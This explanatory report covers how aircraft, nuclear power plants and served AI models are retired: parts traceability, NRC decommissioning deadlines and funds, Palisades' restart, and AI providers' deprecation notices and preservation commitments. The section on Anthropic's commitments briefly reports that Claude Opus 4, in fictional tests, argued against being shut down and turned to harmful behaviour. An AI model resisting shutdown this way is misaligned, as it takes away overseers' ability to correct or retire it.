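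Even display flying can depend on manufacturers' support. The last airworthy Vulcan, a British bomber from the 1950s, flew at air shows on a permit until 2015, when the companies that provided its technical support withdrew. Enthusiasts had the money and the aircraft, but they could not take responsibility for its engineering themselves. A Concorde would have been harder to support, since it carried passengers at twice the speed of sound.

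### Taking aircraft apart

Most retired airliners are dismantled for spare parts. An engine or landing gear from a scrapped aircraft may be worth more than the rest of the aircraft, and for a type that is out of production, retired aircraft may be the main source of some components. The buyer needs a record, which engineers call *traceability*, of which aircraft a part came from, what repairs it has had and whether an approved organisation has inspected it. A part without this record may be sound, but the buyer has no way to show that it is.

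Traceability matters most for *life-limited parts*, such as the discs in a jet engine, which must come out of service after a set number of cycles even if they look undamaged. Metal fatigue builds up with every flight, and a disc that bursts can throw fragments through the aircraft. The type certificate holder for the aircraft or engine sets the cycle limits.

Suppose a disc has a limit of 20,000 cycles and has done 18,500. With only 1,500 left, it is worth little. If a dishonest dealer changes the record to 8,500, the next airline will believe the disc has 11,500 left and may run it to a true total of 30,000 cycles, 50% over the limit. An inspection on arrival might find nothing wrong, since fatigue can stay invisible until late in a part's life.

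Civic Source's *Title 49, Chapter 447* lists separate sections of US law on life-limited parts and on revoking certificates for counterfeit-parts offences. Under FAA rules, whoever removes a life-limited part must use a method that stops others from installing it beyond its limit. They can attach a tag, keep a record with the part, or store it apart from usable stock. They can also cut up a part that has no life left. Destruction is the safest method, because a thief can remove a tag or paint over a mark.

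Parts from crashed aircraft can also return to the market. After an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed in the mountains near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, thieves took parts from the wreck, some of which reportedly turned up with dealers in Miami. The airline circulated a list of the missing parts with their serial numbers so that buyers could recognise them. An owner can make such a list only if it kept good records before the aircraft was lost.

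The incentive to sell doubtful parts grows as a type gets older, because new parts become scarce while the remaining operators still need them. MD-11s that UPS has retired could supply FedEx with parts until 2032. Care will still be needed after the last MD-11 is scrapped, because some MD-11 engines belong to families that also power other types, and someone could still buy a worn disc from one of them.

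## What is still owed when a nuclear power plant shuts down for good?

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, whose duties follow its aircraft wherever airlines fly them, a nuclear operator has duties at one site, and many of them start only when the reactor shuts down for good. The operator has to keep the fuel cool, and either take the plant apart or guard it for decades. It pays for this with money it set aside while the plant was selling electricity. Finally, it must show that the site is clean enough for other people to use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American plants, and its *General Requirements for Decommissioning Nuclear Facilities* (1988) introduced the planning, timing and funding rules that the current rules are based on.

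### Why the danger outlasts operation

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by dropping control rods into the core, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. This decay heat is roughly 6% of full power at the moment of shutdown. At Palisades, a plant on Lake Michigan with a thermal output of about 2,565 megawatts, it would be about 150 megawatts at shutdown and still around 10 megawatts a day later. A reactor that has just shut down therefore needs continued cooling to stay safe.

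Workers move the *spent fuel* from the reactor to a deep pool on the site, where water cools it and blocks its radiation. After several years, air is enough to cool it, and workers can seal it in steel canisters inside concrete, which the industry calls dry storage. The fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Federal law required the US government to start taking it away in 1998, but the government still has nowhere to put it, so the fuel remains at the plants.

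*Contamination* is radioactive material that has settled where it should not be, such as inside pipes, in concrete or in the soil under a leaking tank. Workers can wash it off, scrape it away or dig it up. They can't clean *activated steel* this way, because neutrons from the core have made some of the atoms in the metal itself radioactive. This happens in the reactor vessel and its inner parts. Much of the early danger comes from cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years. Caesium-137, which is common in contamination, takes about 30 years to lose half.

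fraction left = 0.5 ^ (years since shutdown ÷ half-life)

| Years since shutdown | Cobalt-60 left | Caesium-137 left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 79% |
| 30 | 2% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 32% |

Waiting therefore helps far more with steel than with contaminated soil. Even the steel does not become ordinary scrap, because it also contains longer-lived substances such as nickel-63, which has a half-life of about a century.

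### The American sequence

Section 50.82 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.82) governs the closure of a power reactor. The main deadlines, according to eCFR's *Termination of license*, the government's online text as of July 2026, are these:

| When | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days of deciding to close for good | certifies the decision to the NRC in writing |
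| Once the fuel is out of the reactor vessel | certifies its removal |
| Within 2 years of shutdown | submits a report on the planned work |
| 90 days after the NRC receives the report | may begin major dismantling |
| By 31 March each year after submitting a site-specific cost estimate | reports what it has spent and what is left |
| At least 2 years before the licence ends | submits a licence termination plan |
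| Within 60 years of shutdown | completes decommissioning |

Once the NRC has put both certifications on file, the licence no longer allows the operator to run the reactor or put fuel back into it. But the licence stays in force, even past its expiry date, until the NRC ends it in writing. Until then, 10 CFR 50.51, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the owner to keep the plant and its spent fuel in a safe condition.

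The NRC calls the report due within two years the *post-shutdown decommissioning activities report*. It contains a schedule, a site-specific cost estimate and the operator's reasons for thinking that existing environmental studies cover the work. The NRC invites comments and holds a public meeting near the plant, but the rule does not require it to approve the report. When the NRC stopped requiring prior approval in 1996, it reasoned that operators already did comparable heavy work, such as replacing steam generators, under their ordinary licences. Local groups and some state governments object that nobody has to change the plan in response to residents' comments.

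Under the rule, the operator may not do anything that would prevent eventual unrestricted use of the site, cause significant environmental effects that nobody has reviewed, or leave too little money to finish. It must also write to the NRC before departing from the reported plan or significantly changing the schedule. A separate rule, 10 CFR 72.218, requires an operator that stores fuel under the NRC's general licence to show how it will manage that fuel before it starts decommissioning the equipment needed to move it. Without this requirement, a contractor could scrap the only crane able to lift a canister while fuel still had to be moved.

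### Sixty years, and sometimes longer

The 60-year limit dates from 1988, when the NRC allowed 50 years for radioactive decay and ten for dismantling and cleaning, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule for decommissioning timelines, groundwater protection* (2026). The current rule permits a longer period only when necessary to protect public health and safety. A shortage of waste disposal sites or the presence of other reactors nearby can help justify an extension.

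The NRC can extend the 60-year limit. Dresden Unit 1 in Illinois, which stopped in 1978 and shares a site with two working reactors, was exempted from it in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The new deadline is 20 years after either of the other reactors shuts down, and 2071 at the latest, according to PRIA's *NRC Grants Nuclear Plant Over 60 Years for Decommissioning*, an automated summary of the notice. That could be 93 years after Unit 1 stopped. PRIA's *Nuclear Plant Gains Decades for Safe Decommissioning Cleanup* reports that the NRC justified an exemption on the ground that delay reduces the risk to nearby power systems. Heavy demolition beside a running reactor could cut a cable or block an access road that the reactor needs. An impact analysis under IEC 61508 would have to consider the same kind of effect on adjacent equipment.

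The NRC now wants to make extensions easier to get. On 1 September 2026 it proposed a rule that includes "easing administrative timelines for decommissioning" (NRC, 2026). The 60-year limit would remain, but an operator seeking more time would no longer have to show that the delay would not harm public health and safety. NRC staff would instead focus on the parts of the request most important to safety. The NRC estimates that each exemption request avoided would save the industry $5,920 and the agency $39,500, according to Nuclear News. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of dismantling a reactor, so the practical effect will depend on how many more owners decide to wait. A second proposal would clarify the decommissioning requirements, including how owners may use their funds, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). Neither proposal is law yet.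 The NRC planned to issue both final rules on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

### How clean the site has to be

The licence termination plan has to describe the remaining contamination, dismantling and clean-up, and the final radiation survey. The NRC must approve this plan, so full regulatory approval comes near the end of the process. The NRC then terminates the licence if the operator has followed the plan and the survey shows that the site, counting any land released earlier, meets the limit.

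Under 10 CFR Part 20, subpart E, radioactivity left by the plant may give a typical member of the most exposed group no more than 0.25 millisieverts (mSv) a year, and the operator must go lower where it reasonably can. The limit is about a twelfth of the roughly 3 mSv a year that Americans receive from natural sources. Because the future residents do not live there yet, the operator measures radioactivity in the soil and buildings, then calculates the dose for an assumed use, often by a family that lives on the land, drinks from a well and eats vegetables from the garden. The calculated dose depends heavily on the assumed use.

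If the operator can't clean the site that far, the NRC may release it with lasting restrictions, such as a ban on housing. The operator then has to show that if the restrictions failed, the dose would stay below a higher limit, normally 1 mSv a year. Some people think 0.25 mSv is too lenient, and Maine set a limit of 0.10 mSv for the site of its only nuclear plant. The federal figure may change, since the NRC is due to finish rewriting its radiation protection rules in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

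Much of a site can be released from its licence while the fuel stays. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the fuel storage area will remain under the NRC licence until the fuel is removed and the owner has decommissioned the storage installation, according to PRIA's *NRC Clears Decommissioning of Oyster Creek Nuclear Plant*. No one knows when that will be, because it depends on the government finding somewhere to put the fuel.

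### Money outside the operator's control

A closed plant earns nothing, so the NRC requires operators to secure the money beforehand. The rule is 10 CFR 50.75, and NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* gives a formula for the minimum amount. For a pressurised water reactor (the commonest type) with a thermal output P between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts, the minimum in millions of 1986 dollars is:

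75 + 0.0088 × P

For Palisades that comes to $97.6 million. The operator then multiplies by a factor for rising costs:

0.65 × L + 0.13 × E + 0.22 × B

L, E and B are current labour, energy and waste burial costs as multiples of their 1986 levels. If, for illustration, labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial ten times as much, the factor is 1.95 + 0.39 + 2.2 = 4.54, and the minimum for Palisades is about $443 million. Burial makes up almost half of that total, although its weight in the formula is less than a quarter.

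The minimum leaves out some large costs, because it does not cover storing spent fuel or demolishing buildings that are not radioactive. Southern California Edison estimated in 2014 that it would cost $4.4 billion to decommission two reactors at its San Onofre plant, between Los Angeles and San Diego:

| San Onofre Units 2 and 3 | Estimate, 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Work needed to end the licence | $2.1 billion |
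| Managing spent fuel | $1.3 billion |
| Restoring the site | $1.0 billion |

With the same illustrative factor, the NRC's formula would give a minimum of about $950 million for the two reactors, less than half of the first item alone. An operator that had saved only that much would have been far short, so the NRC asks for a rough cost estimate about five years before the expected closure and a detailed one within two years after closure.

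Most operators pay into a trust over the plant's working life. The trust must be separate from the company's assets and outside its administrative control, so the money is still there if the company gets into trouble. A company taking over a licence can instead pay the whole sum at once. The NRC also accepts insurance, guarantees from a parent company and some customer contracts. A guarantee is weaker than cash because the parent may fail at the same time as the plant. Unless the owner is a regulated utility, the fund's managers may not invest in the owner's securities or those of other reactor owners.

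The NRC also restricts withdrawals. The operator may spend 3% of the formula amount on planning, or about $13 million in the Palisades example. It may spend another 20%, or $89 million, once it has certified the shutdown and 90 days have passed since the NRC received its report. To spend more, it must first submit the site-specific estimate. Every withdrawal must be for decommissioning and leave enough to put the reactor into safe storage if something unexpected happens.

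Funds can grow while the plant stands idle, and the rules let operators count on a return of up to 2% a year above inflation. Over 50 years that multiplies a fund by about 2.7. A company with too little money can therefore show enough on paper by planning to delay the work. But if the costs of labour and burial also rise 2% a year faster than general prices, the delay does not reduce the shortfall. The annual report is meant to reveal such a shortfall, and an operator whose fund no longer covers the remaining cost must provide additional financial assurance.

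Section 50.75 also requires the operator to keep details of significant spills, drawings of buried pipes and other places where contamination may be out of reach, and a map of the licensed land, all in an identified location until the licence ends. IEC 61508 sets no period for keeping decommissioning records. When a crew dismantles a plant 40 years after shutdown, a note about a leak in 1983 may be their only clue that the soil under a building is contaminated.

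### The international requirements

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set its decommissioning requirements in *Decommissioning of Facilities* (2014), usually called GSR Part 6. These requirements bind the IAEA's own operations and those it assists, and countries apply them through national law.

Under GSR Part 6, planning for decommissioning begins when engineers design the plant. They can choose low-cobalt steel, which reduces activation, and leave a route for removing large components. Before construction, the operator surveys the site's natural radioactivity so that it can later tell how much the plant has added. It submits a first decommissioning plan with its licence application and updates the plan throughout the plant's life. In the United States, duties before closure are mainly financial, although a separate NRC rule requires newer designs to limit contamination and make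 decommissioning easier.

GSR Part 6 and US rules differ more after shutdown. Under GSR Part 6, the regulator must approve a final decommissioning plan before dismantling starts, and the operator is expected to submit it, typically within two to five years of shutdown. In the United States, dismantling can be almost complete before the NRC has to approve a plan.

GSR Part 6 recognises two strategies. The preferred one is *immediate dismantling*, in which work begins soon after shutdown and continues until the site is free of restrictions. The other is *deferred dismantling*, in which the operator removes the fuel, makes the plant secure and waits, often for decades. American operators call this SAFSTOR, from "safe storage", and may choose it freely within the 60 years.

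The best argument for waiting is that it lowers the dose to workers. Suppose cutting up some pipework takes 200 hours in a place where cobalt-60 gives 0.5 mSv an hour. The crew would receive a total of 100 mSv if they did it straight away, and about 2 mSv if they waited 30 years. Remote-controlled cutting tools weaken this argument, because they can keep people away from the most radioactive parts. Waiting also means losing the people who know the plant. An operator who remembers which valve leaked in the 1990s can help a crew next year but probably won't be there in 2060. Buildings decay, guards and inspections cost money every year, and the company may no longer exist when the work has to be paid for. Waiting is more reasonable when a neighbouring reactor is still running, or when there is nowhere to send the waste.

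*Entombment* means encasing all or part of a plant in concrete or another long-lasting material and leaving it there. The United States did this to a few small reactors around 1970, including Hallam in Nebraska and Piqua in Ohio. GSR Part 6 does not accept entombment as a decommissioning strategy for a planned shutdown and allows it only in exceptional circumstances, such as after a severe accident. Entombment in effect turns the site into a waste repository, but the plant's builders chose the site for its access to cooling water and customers rather than for suitable geology.

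The IAEA also expects the operator to revise the safety assessment as the hazards change. The NRC proposed a version of this for emergency planning, with four levels of requirements that decrease as the radiological risk falls (Federal Register, 2022). The levels broadly correspond to the state of the fuel, from hot fuel in the pool to no fuel on site. A plant whose fuel has cooled for years in sealed canisters does not need an evacuation plan designed for a reactor at full power.

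### New hazards during the work: San Onofre, 2018

Radiological risk falls over the course of decommissioning, but it can rise during particular tasks. Sawing through a contaminated pipe releases dust that was harmless while it stuck to the metal. Cutting torches can start fires, and crews must eventually remove the ventilation system that contained the dust. They also lift very heavy objects in buildings laid out for operating the plant rather than dismantling it.

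At San Onofre, Edison was moving spent fuel from pools into dry storage. This removes a hazard, because a pool depends on pumps and a water supply, while a canister in dry storage cools by natural air flow. But the fuel first has to be moved. On 3 August 2018, a crew from the contractor Holtec was lowering a canister into an underground concrete vault. The canister held 37 fuel assemblies and weighed about 50 tons, and the gap around it was very small. It caught on a metal guide ring near the top of the vault. The crew could not see this and kept lowering the lifting gear until the slings went slack, which they took to mean that the canister had reached the bottom.

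For most of an hour, only the ring held the canister, about 18 feet (5.5 metres) above the floor. A technician noticed that the radiation readings were too high for a canister that was fully lowered. The crew then took the canister's weight back on the slings and lowered it to the floor. Nobody was hurt and no radioactive material escaped. Later calculations suggested that the canister would have stayed sealed if it had fallen, although the fuel inside might have been damaged.

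The lifting equipment was designed so that no single failure would drop the load, but that protection depended on tight slings, and the crew unknowingly let them go slack. A camera or a load gauge with an alarm could have alerted the crew within seconds. The public first heard of the event six days later, when a safety worker spoke at a community meeting. NRC inspectors found weaknesses in training, procedures and supervision, and the NRC fined Edison $116,000. Edison resumed moving fuel in July 2019 and finished in August 2020. The case resembles that of the points at Cardiff, where managers also accepted indirect evidence that a job was complete.

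### Reversing a shutdown: Palisades

Palisades is the first American nuclear plant that a company has tried to restart after it was closed for decommissioning. Entergy, its owner, shut it on 20 May 2022, although its licence ran to 2031, and sold it to Holtec, the San Onofre contractor, for dismantling. Workers had removed the fuel from the reactor by 10 June.

A restart was already under discussion before the sale was complete. In March 2022, the head of the federal Energy Department's loan office wrote to Holtec's chief executive about the subsidies a refurbished plant could receive. He estimated the cost at up to $1 billion, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*. Holtec applied for federal money about a week after it took over the plant. By then the two certifications had been submitted, so the licence no longer allowed operation. Because Section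 50.82 contains no procedure for withdrawing them, Holtec had to ask for an exemption, and for changes restoring the operating requirements the NRC had removed from the licence. The NRC approved the main requests in July 2025, and the plant returned to operating status that August, more than three years after it shut.

Restoring the equipment took longer. Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). Radioactive water from the reactor flows inside these tubes and boils clean water outside them, so a crack can let radioactivity into the steam. An owner who plans to restart a plant normally fills idle steam generators with treated water to limit corrosion, but an owner who plans to scrap it has little reason to. It is hard to tell how much of the cracking came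 from the idle years, because the plant had run for half a century.

Holtec reinforced tubes in both generators, replaced nozzles for the control-rod drives, cleaned the primary cooling system with chemicals and inspected the reactor vessel. That list comes from Free Times' *Palisades Nuclear Plant Begins Fuel Loading as Holtec Pursues Historic Restart* (2026). The article gives a wrong date for the planned restart, but at least its account of the tube repairs matches other reports. The last major project was finished in mid-2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026). Holtec, which had never run a nuclear plant, also had to rebuild a staff of licensed operators.

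Fuel loading began on 31 August 2026. In September one assembly tipped 30 degrees after the loading machine released it, and the work stopped. Holtec designed and built a canister to remove it, though residents objected that the method was untested. The NRC approved the plan in October and workers recovered the assembly, but Michigan Public reported on 22 October that neither Holtec nor the NRC yet knew why it had tipped.

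A week later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the plant could restart by the end of November, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). It had not restarted by 30 November, when all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor was in *cold shutdown*, with its cooling water at atmospheric pressure and below 93°C, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still had to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurise the cooling water, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in stages. It has a contractual deadline of March 2027 to supply two rural power cooperatives, which WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026) names as Wolverine Power and Hoosier Energy.

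| Public support for the restart | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | up to $1.52 billion | loan guarantee |
| US Department of Agriculture | $1.3 billion | subsidy to the cooperatives that will buy the power |
| State of Michigan | $300 million | subsidy to Holtec |

The total of these sums is not the cost of the restart, because Holtec is supposed to repay the federal loan and the money for the cooperatives makes the electricity cheaper rather than paying for repairs. But the project did need governments to share the risk. Critics such as Kevin Kamps of the campaign group Don't Waste Michigan call the restart a waste of billions and doubt that the plant can run safely.

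The expense makes sense only if Palisades runs well past 2031, when its licence expires. Holtec told the NRC in 2024 that it intended to apply for 20 more years, to 2051. Holtec also speaks of at least 30 more years of service, which would need a second extension if the plant starts in 2027.

Restarting was possible because nobody had begun to cut up the reactor. Deferred dismantling keeps that option open for a while, though corrosion and the loss of staff make restarting more expensive each year, whereas immediate dismantling rules it out. If Palisades runs again, Holtec will have to go through the whole decommissioning sequence when the plant finally shuts down, starting with a new certification within 30 days, and will have more spent fuel to look after.

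## How are served AI models retired today, and under what rules?

A company that retires a served AI model mostly follows a timetable it wrote itself and can change. The large providers publish these timetables, and customers who build software on a model have to plan around them. For nuclear reactors, by contrast, US federal rules set the steps for closure, from the first certification to the end of the licence.

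### Names, versions and what happens on the date

Customers' software sends requests to a served model over the network through an *API* (application programming interface). Each request names a model. Some names refer to one fixed version and include its date, such as claude-opus-4-1-20250805. Others are *aliases*, which the provider can later point to a different version. Google pointed its alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Software that used the alias got a new model without any change to its code.

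Suppose the factory from the boiler example has a program that sends alarm messages to a served model and shows the attendant the model's plain-language explanations. If the program calls the model by a dated name, the explanations come from one version until the provider retires it. If it uses an alias, they may later come from a model that nobody at the factory has tested.

Even experienced developers can find it hard to tell what happens to an alias. In 2026 one asked on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Clarification needed*, whether the name gpt-5-mini would survive the shutdown of the dated version behind it. OpenAI lists both for shutdown on 11 December 2026, so it will not. Replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, another developer complained that OpenAI had listed the alias gpt-4-turbo without the version it pointed to. OpenAI's list later named both.

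Providers usually announce a model's retirement by email to customers and on a public page, giving a date and a recommended replacement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes four states: active, legacy (no more updates), deprecated (still working, with a replacement named) and retired. Other providers use the same words differently. In Microsoft's API, "Deprecated" means that the model has stopped working, but Microsoft's documentation uses the word for a model that still works for existing customers. A monitoring program written from the documentation alone could therefore mistake a stopped model for a working one.

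What happens after the date depends on the provider:

- Requests fail. Anthropic and OpenAI do this, and Microsoft's service returns the error code 410, "Gone".
- The provider sends the requests to another model. Google now does this for several of its models.
- The customer chooses in advance. On Microsoft's standard service, customers can let Microsoft upgrade them to the replacement or refuse upgrades, in which case their service stops on the retirement date.

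An error would disrupt the factory but would be obvious. With a redirect, the explanations continue, and the attendant may not notice that a different model now writes them.

A redirect doesn't always keep software working either. On 2 November 2026, Google announced that from 1 December it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such notices. The newer model does not accept some older settings, including the ones that control how varied the answers are, so programs that rely on them need changes before the redirect starts. Google's list in June had recommended a different replacement, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a customer who followed that recommendation early would have tested the wrong model.

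### How much notice providers give

| Provider | Minimum notice it publishes | Recent or current case | Notice in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; possibly only 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5, announced on 11 June 2026 for 11 December | 6 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1, announced on 5 June 2026, retired on 5 August | 61 days |
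| Google | "advance notice", with no fixed length | Gemini 2.5 Pro, announced on 2 November 2026, redirected from 1 December | 29 days |
| Microsoft | 60 days, or 30 for previews; retirement date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead | GPT-4.1, version of 14 April 2025, scheduled for 14 October 2026 | date known from launch |

Microsoft gives the earliest warning of a model's retirement date, but it names the official replacement only about 90 to 120 days before that date. It waits because models improve so fast that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers switch. It does not extend retirement dates on request.

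Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest date on which Google might retire each model, but doesn't fix how much notice customers will get. Google gave more than three months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a fully released model, came out on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, Google announced that it was already sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September Google assured customers that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would continue "until further notice", but it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later.

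Anthropic has kept to its minimum of 60 days' notice but no longer gives much more. In January 2025 it announced the retirement of Claude 2 six months ahead, and that June it gave Claude Opus 3 just over six months. All five of its announcements between December 2025 and September 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. That may be enough time to change a model name in a program, but it is short for a hospital or factory that has to validate the replacement and get it approved.

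OpenAI's published policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 and three related models would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. The policy allows a faster timetable where "safety or compliance concerns" require one, but OpenAI cites no such concern in its entry for these models. On 30 October, a poster on OpenAI's developer forum objected that the shutdown came "without required notice". The thread had no replies by mid-November.

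Providers can also change the minimum notice period. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the three-month category covered only specialised variants of its main models in June 2026. By November it also covered image generation models, and on 10 November OpenAI gave GPT Image 2 three months' notice, whereas older image models had received six months in June. OpenAI had also dropped a sentence promising as much notice as reasonably possible when safety or compliance forces an early retirement. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model at short notice over security or compliance problems.

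The emails go to account holders. A provider is better placed than BT was with its telephone lines, because it can see which accounts still send requests to an old model. Anthropic also lets customers download a list of their own use by model. But the provider generally can't see what the answers are used for, or who else depends on them. If the factory bought its alarm program from a software company, the notice goes to that company, which has to pass it on.

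### One model with several end dates

A provider may sell the same model through an app, its own API and other companies' clouds, each with its own schedule. GPT-4.1 has at least four end dates:

| Where customers use GPT-4.1 | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat app | 13 February 2026 |
| Microsoft's cloud service, Foundry | 14 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 |
| Versions that customers trained further on Foundry | 14 October 2027 |

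OpenAI (2026) announced the first date only 15 days ahead and told developers that nothing was changing in the API. This confused some of them. In February, Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, whether a working product was about to fail. According to the accepted answer, only Microsoft's dates applied to that product, and the smaller model Patel used would retire on 31 March under one type of contract and on 1 October under three others.

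Companies that build products on other firms' models set their own retirement dates. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant, Copilot, about four weeks' notice that Copilot would drop both models on 31 July. Google kept accepting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro for four more months. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, although it may adjust this notice period to fit the schedules of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic warns that Amazon's cloud service and one of Google's set their own retirement dates for Claude models.

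A chat app can also retire a model in stages. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT partly by making some of its settings select a newer model. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a user posting as ShaggyBeats complained that choosing GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning now produced answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and more expensive model. A reply confirmed the change and noted that the fast version, GPT-5.5 Instant, was still available. This is only one complaint, so we can't tell from it how many people were surprised. OpenAI has since begun moving users of the free and cheapest plans to another new model, GPT-5.6 Luna. After an earlier round of retirements, it told users that their saved chats now ran on newer models too and that the answers might differ.

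### Why providers retire models

Providers usually explain retirements by pointing to better models, but capacity is the more concrete reason. Anthropic states that it retires models to make room for new releases, and that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

The cost rises this way because the chips that run a model have to hold its weights in their memory. A server loaded with one model can't answer for another until somebody loads different weights, which takes time. Even a rarely used model therefore needs servers standing ready. Suppose, with invented figures, that a server costs $20 an hour and the provider keeps two in each of three regions in case one fails:

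$20 × 8,760 hours × 6 servers ≈ $1.05 million a year

Keeping ten old models running would cost about $10.5 million a year, even if hardly anyone used them. Engineers also have to keep each old model working as the company replaces its software and chips. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi accepts that both costs are real but can't estimate the total even to an order of magnitude. He favours slower, more expensive access to important old models over none.

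Storing the weights costs very little by comparison. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which costs $480 a year to store at $20 per terabyte per month, plus the cost of securing the files. A provider can therefore afford to keep nearly every model it has made while serving only a few.

A model that is expensive to run may stay available if a customer is willing to pay for it. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, by arrangement with its sales team. Providers also sometimes retire a model without a successor. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove its Sora 2 video models from the API on 24 September 2026, and it named no replacement.

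### Anthropic's commitments of November 2025

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to write a *post-deployment report* when it deprecates a model and to store the report with the weights. For the report, staff will interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models.

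Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one performs better, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, and when the scenario left it no acceptable way to object, it resorted to harmful behaviour. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely. The fourth, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

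Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral and included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more help for users attached to a particular model. The company then produced a standard procedure and a support page.

Commentators disagree about how much such an interview can reveal. Simon Willison, a software developer whom thezvi quotes, supports archiving the weights but rejects the idea that a current model has wishes about its own retirement. He calls such models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" and argues that they know nothing about their development or use. Other commentators think models give Anthropic's staff more guarded answers, and want outsiders to conduct some of the interviews. Thezvi doubts that answers given to outsiders are any more genuine, since a model adapts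 to whoever is asking, but he would collect both kinds.

The promises leave a good deal out:

- Anthropic keeps the weights without promising that anyone outside the company can use them.
- It promises to preserve the post-deployment reports, but not to publish them.
- It does not commit to acting on the preferences it records.
- It names nobody to take over the weights if the company closes. Thezvi suggests that Anthropic could arrange this now.

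The announcement also does not mention keeping the software needed to run the weights, or the chips that software was written for. An engineer who wants to run a model again in fifteen years may have to rebuild both.

### Claude Opus 3 after 5 January 2026

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, taking it off general sale, but kept it running. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chat app can still choose the model, and developers can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally.

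Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter, *Claude's Corner*, with weekly essays for at least three months, because the model said in its interview that it wanted to share its reflections outside conversations with users. Staff review each essay before posting it but do not edit it, and they intend to block one only for a strong reason. Anthropic concedes that interview answers can depend on the setting and on how much the model trusts the interviewer, so they are weak evidence of settled preferences.

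Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 because users and researchers were unusually fond of it, and it does not promise to do the same for other models. By early November 2026 it had retired six more: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 3, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to follow on 30 November. Anthropic's list of retirements shows no similar exception for any of them. On the same page, Anthropic repeats its commitment to keep the weights and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

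Other large developers promise less. The retirement policies of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft cover notice, dates and replacements, but don't commit the companies to keeping a model's weights. The companies may well keep them, since storage is cheap and old models are useful for research, but customers can't rely on it. thezvi judged at the time that Anthropic's announcement went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories. Developers don't need to make such a promise for models with published weights, such as Google's Gemma, since anyone can keep a copy.

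### Standards, codes and law

The rules on retiring AI systems are mostly voluntary. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework, a numbered list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve. Under Govern 1.7, the organisation should have procedures to decommission and phase out AI systems safely, without creating new risks or making itself less trustworthy. Under Manage 2.4, it should have a way to replace or deactivate a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and should know who is responsible for doing so.

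The institute's accompanying playbook suggests what a decommissioning policy might cover, including other systems that depend on the retired one, the move to a replacement, and how long to store the old model. This is fairly close to the impact analysis in IEC 61508, but the framework does not make permission to retire a model depend on the results. US companies don't have to follow the framework unless a contract or a law requires it.

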